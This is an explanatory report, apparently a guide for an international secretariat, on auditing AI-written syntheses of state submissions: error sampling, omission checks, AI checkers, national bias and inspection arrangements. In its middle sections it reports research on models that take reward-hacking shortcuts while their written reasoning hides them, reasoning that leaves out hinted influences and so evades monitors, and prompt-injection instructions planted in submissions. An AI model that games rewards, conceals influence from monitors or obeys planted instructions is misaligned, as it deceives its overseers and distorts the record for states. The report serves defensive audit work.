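In the finished reports, citations supported 58.7 per cent of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q, 28.5 per cent in MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent in TrajectoryKit. These systems ran weaker models than the best now available, some of them very small, so the secretariat should expect lower error rates. The difference between the columns is more likely to hold. In the submissions example, the 240 calls that each summarise one submission are probably fairly safe, and the 60 merging calls need most of the checking. In the same study, when the researchers gave AI-Q's final writer extracts from the original documents instead of another agent's notes, the share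 of properly supported sentences rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent on a larger set of questions. The secretariat could give each merging call the key passages of the submissions along with the summaries.

Published rates of citation support vary too much for an institution to adopt one as its own. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which 78 to 94 per cent of citations supported their claims, and another on which the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. The two benchmarks use different tasks and definitions of support. A secretariat needs a rate for its own documents, model and instructions, which it can get by checking an earlier synthesis in full.

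Reviewers also cannot rely on spotting weak claims by eye. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the start-up Forum AI asked four chatbots over 3,100 questions about the news. It found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the finding needs confirmation, but it is a reason to check a random sample of claims. The chatbots also cited state-controlled media in 35 per cent of their answers on foreign policy. Where a synthesis draws on outside sources, the table should therefore name the publisher, since a claim can match its source exactly and still be slanted towards one state.

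### How many claims to check

Suppose an inspector checks 60 of the 600 claims, chosen at random, and 30 of the 600 (5 per cent) are wrong. The inspector finds nothing only if all 30 wrong claims are among the 540 unchecked ones. The first has a chance of 540 in 600 of being there, the second 539 in 599, and so on:

540/600 × 539/599 × … × 511/571 ≈ 0.04.

So if 5 per cent of the claims are wrong, the chance of missing every error is about 4 per cent. If only six claims (1 per cent) are wrong, there are six factors instead of 30, and the chance rises to about 53 per cent. The table gives the chance for some other cases.

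| Wrong claims among the 600 | 60 checked | 120 checked | 235 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 12 | 28% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 53% | 26% | 5% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 61% |

An inspector who checks 60 claims and finds no errors can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 28 of the 600 are wrong. Reporting just that "we checked a tenth of the text and found no errors" would make the text sound more reliable than that. The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every error. If 5 per cent of the claims were wrong, an inspector who overlooks a fifth of errors would find none about 8 per cent of the time.

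A sample of 60 is enough to show that a drafting process has gone badly wrong, but it is too small for a text that states will dispute, because one misstated position can matter more than ten wrong dates. If only one of the 600 claims is wrong, the inspector would have to check 570 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, so it makes sense to check them all. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, people took about ten minutes to judge a sentence. At that pace, 600 claims would take 100 hours, or about three days for four people, which is feasible before a major conference but not for every routine paper.

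As a compromise, the secretariat could check every claim that names a state, counts states or describes how far they agree, and sample the rest. If it can make only 60 checks, it should spread them across the merging calls. For example, if there were 60 calls and each produced ten claims, the inspector could check one claim chosen at random from each call. This would be certain to catch a call that garbled everything it received, whereas a simple random sample of 60 claims would miss all ten of that call's claims about a third of the time.

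### Checking from the submissions to the synthesis

Even a large sample of claims from the synthesis can't reveal what the synthesis omits, so the search for omissions has to start from the submissions. A reader who has not yet seen the synthesis lists the main positions in each submission, then looks for each position in the synthesis and records whether it is present, counted only as part of a total, misstated or missing. With three positions per submission, this makes a second table of 720 rows.

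Many rows will be marked "missing", because a synthesis that kept everything would be as long as the submissions. The secretariat therefore needs a written rule on what it leaves out, such as points outside the agenda, and each omission should fit the rule. The reverse table also shows when the synthesis has selected views unrepresentatively. For example, if the synthesis reports that "several states welcomed the new fund" when three supported it and forty opposed it, the table will show both counts.

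Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, automated a check of this kind. Five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model received only the summary and reconstructed what each speaker had said, and software compared the reconstruction with the original speech. If a speaker's position could not be recovered, the summary had omitted or distorted it.

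A toy debate in the paper shows why the comparison has to be made speaker by speaker. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. A common automatic measure of summary quality gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions, 0.71 to one that left Ringo out, and 0.62 to a legitimate paraphrase. When the summaries were scored speaker by speaker, the paraphrase scored highest, at 0.56, compared with 0.50 and 0.51 for the other two.

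In the real debates, most of the models represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst, and the two smallest left many of them out entirely. Speakers of languages other than English and parties to the right of centre were also represented less well. The language result is less certain, because the Parliament's translations may already have lost some of the meaning and the similarity measure works less well in rarer languages. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention did not remove the bias against the middle. Summarising each speech separately before merging the summaries reduced it considerably, but the differences by language and party remained. The secretariat in the submissions example already works in these two stages, so it should mainly check its reverse table for gaps by language and political group.

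The gaps can be small on average and still systematic. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on opinions from members of the US public. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most people's. The summaries were less representative of participants who said yes, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question about tariffs. Groups drawn at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. Opinions that software identified as unusual also fared worse, but most of them were not from the participants who said yes. A secretariat that checks only states that call themselves outliers would therefore miss unusual arguments from mainstream states.

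Staff leave things out too, so an auditor should ask whether the AI system omits more than they would. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compared short AI-written statements with the press releases of six Swiss parties on 12 popular votes. It grouped simulated lawmakers by viewpoint and counted how many groups each text covered. The AI statements generally covered more. This is a weak comparison, though, because parties write press releases to persuade and have little reason to publicise their divisions. The secretariat could run a fairer test by having staff summarise 20 submissions without AI and applying the same reverse check to both versions.

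Sampling works badly for the reverse check. If the synthesis ignored three of the 240 submissions, a random sample of 24 would miss all three 73 per cent of the time. The secretariat can cover all 240 with little work by sending each participant the rows for its own submission a few days before issuing the synthesis. Participants know their own positions best and have a motive to check the rows. Small delegations and civil-society groups may not have time to answer, so staff should check theirs first.

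### Using a second AI system as the checker

A secretariat could save labour by having another model do the checking, but how well this works depends on the task. Cunningham and colleagues asked three experts to assess a model's extracts of individual speakers' positions, and the experts judged 96 per cent of them accurate and complete. Hirsch and colleagues had a model sort 50 sentences into six categories of support and error, and it agreed with the human verdict in 76 per cent of cases. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, general-purpose models rated whole summaries for qualities such as neutrality, and their ratings never correlated with people's above 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Only one person rated each item, and individual tastes differ, so no judge could have come close to 1. Still, a secretariat should ask an AI checker narrow questions about a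 claim and a passage, not whether the synthesis is fair.

Even an imperfect checker can save a lot of work. Suppose 12 of the 600 claims are wrong, and the checker flags 90 per cent of wrong claims and 5 per cent of correct ones. It will flag about 11 wrong claims and 29 correct ones. Staff then reread about 40 claims instead of 600, and the checker misses about one error.

That calculation assumes that the checker is no more likely to fail on claims the first model got wrong, but the two may fail for the same reasons. Both may work from the same faulty translation, or from the copy of submission 137 that lacks its annex. Both may have learned from similar text to read a state's diplomatically worded refusal as agreement. An instruction hidden in a submission could also affect both.

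Suppose the first model got 30 claims wrong, and the checker catches 90 per cent of errors in tests. If the checker's failures are unrelated to the first model's, three errors remain. But if ten of the 30 errors have a cause that misleads both systems, the checker misses all ten and, on average, two of the other 20. That leaves 12 errors, even though the checker still scores 90 per cent in tests.

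The test must therefore include errors that the first model made. Staff can collect these by checking an earlier synthesis by hand, and then see how many the second system finds. They should also plant errors in correct claims, such as a reversed position, a wrong total, an omitted condition or one state's view attributed to another, and report the results for each kind of error separately. If the second system finds 95 per cent of the planted errors but only 60 per cent of the real ones, the two systems probably share some weaknesses, and staff should use the 60 per cent figure for planning.

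The secretariat can reduce the overlap by choosing a checking model from another supplier and giving it the complete submission in the original language, never the first model's summary. It can also withhold the claim at first and ask the checker an open question, such as "What is this state's position on a binding target?" A second step then compares the answer with the synthesis. This keeps the checker from agreeing with a claim just because it sounds plausible.

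People should read every claim the checker flags and a random sample of those it passes, because the checker will pass errors that both systems share. With 12 wrong claims among about 550 that passed, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about three times in four.

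## Testing what influenced the system's answer

A complete log shows an auditor the full input and output of call 137, but not why the model wrote "opposes" rather than "has reservations about". The state's name, the order of its paragraphs or a habit from training could have influenced the choice, and entry 137 would look the same in each case. The most obvious source for the reason is the model's own explanation of its answer.

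### What the model writes about its own answer

Asking the model afterwards why it gave an answer is of little use. It responds from whatever is in the new prompt and has no record of its earlier calculations, so its explanation will sound plausible whether or not it is true. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer is better evidence, because the answer builds on it. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

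To test faithfulness, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports those figures along with results from repeating the test on 12 open-weight models. This time DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The 12 models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Their overall rate was 69.7 per cent by one method of judging the reasoning and 82.6 per cent by another, so an auditor should not rely on any single figure.

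How often the model's reasoning acknowledged a hint depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4 per cent when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 per cent when it was presented as the professor's opinion, and 35.5 per cent when it was presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. A synthesis is more likely to be affected by influences like the last two. If the prompt for call 137 included last year's synthesis, which said that the state "opposed" a target, the model might repeat that word without mentioning where it came from.

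The influence of passing details is harder still to spot. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which of two flights to book, and added a casual remark, for example that one airline had drawn criticism for its labour practices. Such remarks changed between 31 and 53 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. Another AI system, told exactly which remark to look for, read the reasoning and detected the remark's influence in only 16 per cent of the changed answers. In a coding task, where the remark concerned a software library, it detected 93 per cent. A detection rate measured on one kind of work therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another.

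Duzan and Cooper Stickland also added a standing instruction to focus on practical factors, not background details. Detection fell from 16 to 5 per cent, while the remarks changed almost as many answers as before. A secretariat might well write a similar instruction, such as "Consider only the substance of each submission and disregard who sent it". On this evidence, the instruction could stop the reasoning from mentioning the state's name while the name still affected the summary.

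How the influence reaches the model also matters. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's political or ethical preferences, either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as a set of emails. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to record that decision in its reasoning if the clue came through a tool than if it came in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that their reasoning would be monitored did not reliably close it. An agent that opens the 240 submissions itself receives all of them through a tool.

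An auditor who uses an AI system to read another system's reasoning should also check what the reader bases its judgments on. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes an AI reader that correctly sorted all 22 cases into those influenced by a hint and those not. But every influenced case ended in the hinted answer and every other case ended in the correct one, so a rule that looked only at the final answer would have done just as well.

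### How training can change written reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Models learn partly from software that rewards good results, and sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, such as writing a program that passes its tests but does nothing else. If the grading also covers the written reasoning, a model can score better by not mentioning its shortcuts, even if it still takes them. In October 2026 Google published an estimate of this effect, based on an existing training run that had graded the reasoning directly.

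The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that exposing the reasoning to grading caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

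Less direct pressure may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. The training included a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier version, which was unrelated to shortcuts.

The secretariat cannot tell from its own logs whether a supplier's training had this effect. Before signing a contract, it can ask the supplier whether any part of the training rewarded or penalised the content of the written reasoning. In a report quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning.

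### Why written reasoning is still worth keeping

A mention in the reasoning is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the reasoning for call 137 includes "this state usually opposes targets", the auditor has found a probable influence that the summary would never have shown. The auditor learns very little if no such remark appears. Even at the end of Google's run, the reasoning mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts.

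In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An institution that kept only the answers would lose most of these references. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective at catching shortcuts in coding than watching its actions and outputs alone, even when a weaker model did the reading.

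A model's reasoning can also help reveal instructions that somebody wants to hide. When Duzan and Cooper Stickland told models to act on a detail and hide that they had done so, their monitor detected 60 to 94 per cent of the resulting changes, depending on the task, because the instruction tended to appear in the reasoning. Monitoring the reasoning could therefore help detect a supplier's hidden standing instructions, which are missing from the log of the secretariat's gateway because they never pass through it.

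Institutions may not always be able to read a model's reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, called this a "new and fragile opportunity". *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several threats to it, including models that reason in internal numbers instead of text. Some suppliers already withhold the full text. For the Claude 4.5 models, Duzan and Cooper Stickland could obtain the reasoning only after another processing step had summarized it.

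The log should therefore record whether each entry holds the full reasoning, a summary or none. For a sample of calls, the auditor can apply two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains every step needed to reach the output. If the reasoning for call 137 never discusses the passage that "opposes" is based on, its coverage is poor, and the auditor should give it little weight. Suppliers could publish similar figures for each model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes five indicators, the first of which is whether the model needs written reasoning to solve complex problems.

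### Changing one thing in the input

An auditor can run a call with and without a single change to the input, instead of relying on the model's explanation of its answer. If the outputs consistently differ, the change caused the difference. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it works with a closed model as long as the supplier still offers the same version.

| Change | What a consistent difference would show | What could mislead the auditor |
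|---|---|---|
| Swap the names of two states | The model describes the same position differently depending on who holds it | Other details that identify the state, such as its capital |
| Reorder the summaries in a merging call | A submission's place in the prompt affects how much weight it gets | Related submissions that make sense only in sequence |
| Translate a submission | The language affects how the model describes the position | A translation that changed the meaning |
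| Remove one submission | That submission affected the synthesis | Near-identical submissions, any one of which can stand in for the others |

An auditor can misread the results of the test in the last row. If five members of a bloc send almost the same text, removing any one text may leave the synthesis unchanged, and the auditor might conclude that none of the five had any influence. Removing all five together is a better test of their influence. In other cases, the synthesis should change. If eleven states opposed a binding target and the auditor removes one state's submission, the count in the synthesis should fall to ten.

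An auditor can also test for contradictions by asking in one call whether submission 137 supports a binding target and in another whether it opposes one. If the system answers "yes" both times, at least one answer is wrong, even if both come with convincing reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such contradictions in standard test questions, with no planted hints, and found that even models trained to reason were not entirely faithful.

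Before any of these tests, the auditor should run the unchanged prompt repeatedly to see how much the answers vary. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of a state's name.

### A worked example with two states

Suppose an auditor suspects that the model favours State A over State B. The auditor chooses 100 passages from different submissions, each of which could plausibly have come from either state, and has the model summarise every passage once under each name, which takes 200 calls. A reader then rates each summary, with the names blanked out, as opposed to, reserved about or supportive of a binding target.

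In 60 of the 100 pairs, both summaries get the same rating. In the other 40, the ratings differ, and in 28 of those the summary is more supportive under State A's name. The auditor decided beforehand to count "more supportive" as favourable in this test.

If the names made no difference, each of the 40 changes would be equally likely to favour either state, like the toss of a coin. The auditor would have been just as concerned by 28 changes in favour of State B, so the calculation has to cover both directions:

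2 × [C(40,28) + C(40,29) + … + C(40,40)] ÷ 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.017.

Here C(40,28) is the number of ways to choose 28 changes out of 40. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2 per cent of the time. This is reasonable evidence that this version of the model, with this prompt, describes the same words as more supportive when they are attributed to State A.

The evidence of favouritism is the uneven split of the 40 changes. The changes alone are not evidence, because random variation could account for many of them. If there were no bias, the probability of such a split would be 2 per cent. This does not mean that there is a 98 per cent chance of bias, because how likely bias is also depends on what else the auditor knows.

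The size of the effect is uncertain too, because the observed share of 70 per cent (28 out of 40) is compatible with anything from about 54 to 82 per cent. The result doesn't show whether the model describes State A too favourably or State B too harshly. To find out, the auditor can summarise the same passages with no state named and see which of the named versions differs more from the unnamed one. The result also leaves open whether paragraph 44 is wrong, because most summaries did not change.

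An auditor who tests many pairs of states will find some uneven splits by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no bias, the chance that at least one looks as uneven as this is about 28 per cent. The auditor should therefore write down which states to compare before starting, and repeat any striking result with fresh passages. The passages should also come from different submissions, because a hundred runs of the same paragraph would show only how the model treats that paragraph.

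A result close to even would not show that the model treats the two states equally either. If the true split were 60 to 40 in favour of State A, a test with only 40 changed pairs would reach the customary 5 per cent significance threshold about one time in five. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that split, the auditor would need nearly 200 changed pairs, or almost 500 pairs in total at the same rate of change. The model calls would be cheap, but reading a thousand summaries would take several days.

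### Measured national slant

Researchers have run similar tests on foreign-policy tasks and found that models do treat states differently. The direction depends on the task.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models give different advice when the countries in a scenario change. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and the company Scale AI built the benchmark from 400 scenarios about crises, interventions, agreements and alliances, many with blanks for the countries involved. Filling the blanks in different ways produced 66,473 questions. All seven models tested showed some bias between countries, and they often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. The scenarios have no correct answers, so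 the benchmark can show that a model treats countries differently but not which treatment is right.

Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, tried to use 722 Security Council records to establish correct answers against which to measure national bias. They tested four fairly small models on the five permanent members. In one test, the models voted in each member's place on 66 draft resolutions that had failed. All four portrayed the United States, the United Kingdom and France as more supportive than they had been. GPT-4o mini portrayed China and Russia as much more opposed than they had been, while the other three models stayed closer to their records.

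In another test, Choi and colleagues gave the models resolutions that the Council had adopted, told them that a permanent member had vetoed each one, and asked which member it was. Mistral's model named Russia about 584 times out of some 650, and never named the United Kingdom. GPT-4o mini named the United States most often, about 394 times compared with 240 for Russia.

Two of the tests asked models to rank the five countries, for example by their contribution to human rights, and these showed the most consistent bias against China. But the researchers had to construct the "unbiased" ranking from votes on failed resolutions. That ranking puts China first on human rights, which many delegations would dispute, so part of the measured bias may come from the ranking itself. The test closest to a secretariat's work compared neutral headlines with headlines written to flatter or criticise a country.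 The effects were small on average, though all four models showed a slight bias against Russia and in favour of France.

The results of a larger study, *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), suggest a different conclusion. Chupilkin had four models vote on 5,555 General Assembly resolutions without representing any state. GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent of them, Gemini 88.5 per cent, Claude Sonnet 77.8 per cent and DeepSeek 37.8 per cent. Chupilkin then placed models and states on a common scale, using a statistical method that gives more weight to votes on which states disagree. For the years since 2001, the three American models were closest to Russia among the permanent members, DeepSeek was closest to France, and all four models were farthest from the United States.

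This does not mean that GPT-5 favours Russia. The resolutions had all passed, and many appeal to principles that are easy to endorse, such as keeping outer space peaceful. States also consider who proposed a text and what it would commit them to. GPT-5 was closer to China than to Russia on a simpler measure of how often two voters agree.

Choi and colleagues measured what models expect particular states to do, while Chupilkin measured which texts models endorse when they aren't representing anyone. A model can endorse most resolutions that the United States opposed and still expect a veto to come from Russia. A secretariat therefore cannot infer a model's slant from its developer's nationality, or from its score on a task that differs from the secretariat's own. Most of the models tested are well behind the best now available, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

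A model can also score well on UN tasks without being neutral. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) introduced UNBench, which uses Security Council records from 1994 to 2024 to test models on four tasks covering the stages of a resolution. A model may predict votes well because it has learned how each state usually votes. The same knowledge could distort a summary when a state has changed its position. If State B has opposed binding targets for twenty years and cautiously accepts one in submission 137, the model may well miss the change. A test on the secretariat's own submissions should therefore include some from states that have recently changed position.

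### Instructions planted in a submission

The prompts contain the submissions, so any of the 240 participants could include an instruction telling the summarising model to stress one position or play down another. Engineers call this prompt injection. The model receives its real instructions and the submission as one stretch of text, and may follow an instruction from either.

Models have become better at resisting such attacks. According to thezvi, Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted them "in most test scenarios". But a participant needs only one attack to succeed, and has a motive to try if the synthesis will shape the negotiations.

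An auditor should begin by comparing the text that the software extracted from each file with what a person sees on the page. The auditor should examine any text that only the software can read, whether in the body, an annex, a comment or the file's properties, and search for passages in any language that address an AI system or give instructions about the summary. A summary much longer or more positive than the submission justifies is also a warning sign.

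If an auditor finds a suspicious passage, they can run the call twenty times with it and twenty times without it. If the summaries differ consistently, the passage had an effect. If they don't, it probably did not affect that summary, though the auditor should still report it. The system's reasoning may also help, since explicit instructions tend to appear there, but the results of Gema and colleagues suggest that they are less likely to appear when the document arrives through a tool.

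Finding hidden text does not prove that a state meant to manipulate the synthesis. Files often contain remnants of earlier drafts, and a delegation may have reused someone else's template. The auditor should report what the hidden text said and what effect it had on the summary, and leave the question of how it got there to an inquiry where the delegation can respond. A visible request, such as "we ask the secretariat to reflect our concerns fully", is ordinary advocacy.

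The two-stage design in the submissions example limits the damage that an instruction in a submission can do. An instruction in submission 58 reaches only the call that summarises that submission, unless the model copies it into the summary, which then goes to a merging call. If the secretariat put twenty submissions into one prompt, an instruction in any of them could alter how the model described the other nineteen.

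### Looking inside the model

For every token, a model computes long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent and how they affect the output. An auditor who has the model's weights can use two interpretability methods to follow up on an input-change test.

A probe is a small program trained to recognise some property from a model's internal numbers, such as whether the model is processing an instruction or ordinary text. Google already uses probes among the safeguards on its models, according to thezvi. A probe might flag a planted instruction that a search for suspicious wording had missed. But it can show only that information is present, not that it affected the answer. A model that reads State A's name will carry some trace of it internally, even if it summarises the passage perfectly.

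Patching tests whether particular numbers inside the system affect its answer. The auditor runs call 137 once under State A's name and once under State B's, then copies some of the internal numbers from the first run into the second. If the second summary changes from "opposes" to "has reservations about", the copied numbers carried at least part of the influence. This could help show whether the difference came from the name itself or from some other detail that changed with it.

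The evidence for using these methods in audits is still limited. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* used patching, mainly on a small DeepSeek model, to study answers that changed when a supposed authority endorsed an option. Only 48 of the 112 changed answers met its strict criteria for such tests. It also warns that an influence may be easy to detect in the reasoning without having a single identifiable location inside the model. Duzan and Cooper Stickland think that monitors with access to internals may recover signals that a reader of the text would miss, but the results of their early experiment on a small model's internals did not carry over from one kind of task to another.

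For now, a secretariat should treat a finding from inside the model as a lead and confirm it by changing the input and counting how often the answer changes. Delegations can understand and repeat a test with swapped names, but few employ anyone who could check a claim about the model's internal numbers. Interpretability is more useful in audits for hidden objectives, where the auditor may not know which input to change.

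## Choosing who inspects and what they may see

Almost every test described so far requires something the secretariat or its supplier controls. An inspector cannot replay call 137 without the log, or study a closed model's internal numbers without the supplier's help. A court or regulator could often compel a company to give such access, but an international institution can usually refuse without facing either.

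### Why access depends on consent

The UN's protection comes from the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, reproduced in the British government's treaty collection (FCDO 1950). Section 2 exempts the UN from all legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity in a particular case, and even then a court may not enforce its judgment by, for example, seizing a server. Section 3 makes the UN's premises inviolable and bars searches of its property, whoever holds it. Section 4 protects all documents that the UN owns or holds, wherever they are. Many other international organisations have similar protection under their own treaties or their agreements with host countries.

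Suppose the secretariat in the submissions example belongs to the UN. Because the UN has legal immunity, a state that thinks paragraph 44 misreports its position cannot get a court order to release the log, and a national data-protection authority cannot send its staff into the server room. The immunity is justified, because without it the host country's courts could go through the papers of a body that is supposed to serve all its members equally. But it means an inspector sees only what the institution's own rules allow, and the member states have to write those rules.

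The supplier has no such immunity, and the institution cannot grant access to what it does not have, such as the model's weights, the supplier's hidden instructions or the training data. The supply contract therefore has to require the supplier to cooperate with any inspector the institution appoints. It should also state that prompts, answers and logs belong to the institution. The Convention covers UN property held by others, but a court might regard usage records on a cloud company's servers as the company's property. An institution has the most leverage to negotiate these terms before it signs the contract, and very little once a dispute has begun.

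### Who could inspect

No candidate is strong in every respect.

| Candidate | Independence | Skill | Legal power | Acceptability to states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institution's oversight office | Part of the institution, but plans its own work | Knows the institution's systems and files | Wide access to staff and records | Fair |
| Joint Inspection Unit | Outside the bodies it reviews | Management reviews | Access on efficiency and use of funds; cannot bind anyone | High |
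| Board of Auditors | National audit offices | Records and recalculation | Access to accounts and the records behind them | High |
| Ombudsman | Separate from the administration | Law and procedure | Strong in the EU, narrow in the UN | High where states can complain to one |
| Experts named by states | Free of the secretariat, but not of their governments | Varies widely | None unless the rules grant it | Each state trusts its own |
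| Commercial or non-profit auditor | Depends on who pays | Strongest on AI models | Only what the contract gives | Depends on its nationality and clients |
| Supplier | None | Knows the model best | Controls the model | Low among its home state's rivals |
| The public | High | Varies widely | None | Needs nobody's approval |

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) could start soonest, because it already works inside the organisation. OIOS (2026) describes a workplan built around key risks, so the office would probably examine AI-written documents only if somebody had first identified them as a key risk. OIOS's *Evaluation of Digital Transformation in the United Nations Secretariat* (2026) covered 1,217 digital initiatives and classed 1.5 per cent of them, about 18, as AI-assisted. It drew on documents, interviews, group discussions and a survey that 2,259 staff answered. These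 methods can show whether staff find a tool useful, but not whether a chatbot for official documents gives correct answers. The evaluation also found that most initiatives had no structured performance indicators and relied on basic usage figures, so an inspector might find data on how many people used a tool but none on its accuracy.

The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) is the only external oversight body that covers the whole UN system. Its 11 inspectors come from 11 countries, including the United States, Russia, Angola and Antigua and Barbuda, but not China. The UNFCCC secretariat is not listed by name among the JIU's 28 participating organisations, so climate delegates would have to find out whether the entry "United Nations" includes it.

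The JIU does not appear to have reviewed the use of AI as a subject of its own in its recent work. Joint Inspection Unit (2026) lists six reports for 2025, none of them about AI, and six new reviews for 2026, none with AI as its main subject. One of the new reviews deals with digital transformation and is meant to help organisations that are adopting AI, among other technologies. A review of data governance was already under way in 2025. Delegations that want a review of AI in official documents should therefore ask for one. There is precedent for this. After a management crisis at UNOPS, the UN's project-services agency, the executive boards of several agencies asked the JIU to examine how they governed and oversaw those agencies, according to UN Today.

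A JIU review would suit the general question of whether secretariats check AI-written text properly, but not the quarrel over paragraph 44. The JIU's statute limits its investigations to the efficiency of services and the proper use of funds, so it could not rule on whether account 0388 softened "opposes" on purpose. It also works mostly by asking people. In 2025 it used 66 questionnaires and 8 surveys and held 868 interviews and meetings, according to its secretariat's annual report (Joint Inspection Unit). Seven of that year's reviews ran over into 2026, which is too slow for a text that states will negotiate from within weeks. Organisations are also free to ignore its recommendations. They accepted 78.8 per cent of those issued from 2017 to 2024 and reported carrying out 81.2 per cent of the accepted ones, or 64 per cent of the total. Of all the recommendations issued in 2024, they have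 so far reported carrying out 30 per cent.

The UN Board of Auditors consists of the heads of three national audit offices, whom the General Assembly appoints. It mainly audits accounts, and for 2024 it gave 17 sets of audited financial statements to ACABQ, the committee that advises the Assembly on budgets. But its members can draw on the staff of their national audit offices. TCU's *Artificial Intelligence Strengthens Oversight of the UN Pension Fund* describes how TCU, Brazil's audit court and a current member, recalculated every new pension award that the UN staff pension fund had certified in 2025 up to October, instead of taking a sample. There were 11,356 awards, worth $603.5 million. A team that can do this could also organise the replay of 300 model calls. Judging the results takes a different skill because, unlike a pension amount, a summary has no single correct answer. The auditing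 profession was also still writing its rules on AI when the European Court of Auditors drew up its AI strategy for 2026 to 2030, which includes a plan to adopt "upcoming" requirements for auditing AI.

An ombudsman acts on complaints, which suits a delegation that objects to one misreported paragraph. In the evaluator case, the European Ombudsman obtained a detailed account of how experts had used AI but could only suggest changes. Ombudsmen in UN organisations instead mediate workplace disputes among staff, so a state could not take its complaint to them.

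The European Ombudsman's office also shows how an inspector can come to depend on a body it inspects. The office investigates the European Commission, among other bodies, but is trying out GPT@EC, an AI tool that the Commission runs. According to the Ombudsman, an agreement between the two is meant to keep Commission staff from seeing the office's drafts and case files without its authorisation. Any inspector in the same position should insist on such a clause. It would be safer still to keep files about the Commission's own AI tools off the Commission's servers.

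States would trust experts they named themselves, but a secretariat could not receive 190 inspectors. Donor governments already put secretariats under a milder form of this pressure. Miranda Hita (2025), in *Review of Donor-Led Assessments of United Nations System Organizations*, examined the extra oversight that donors request in connection with voluntary contributions. The JIU had raised the problem in 2017, and this review found that the demands had since intensified. They conflict with the UN's single audit principle, under which the appointed external auditor does the external audit and everybody relies on the result. For AI logs, the principle also prevents a large donor from using its money to read more of the log than the small states whose positions are in it.

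### Who pays the inspector

Specialist firms and non-profit groups know most about testing models, but their sources of income can compromise them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude from the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard that auditors run this risk when a few large clients provide most of their revenue. Their remedies include disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and industry. They also want alternatives to the usual arrangement in which the audited company pays the auditor.

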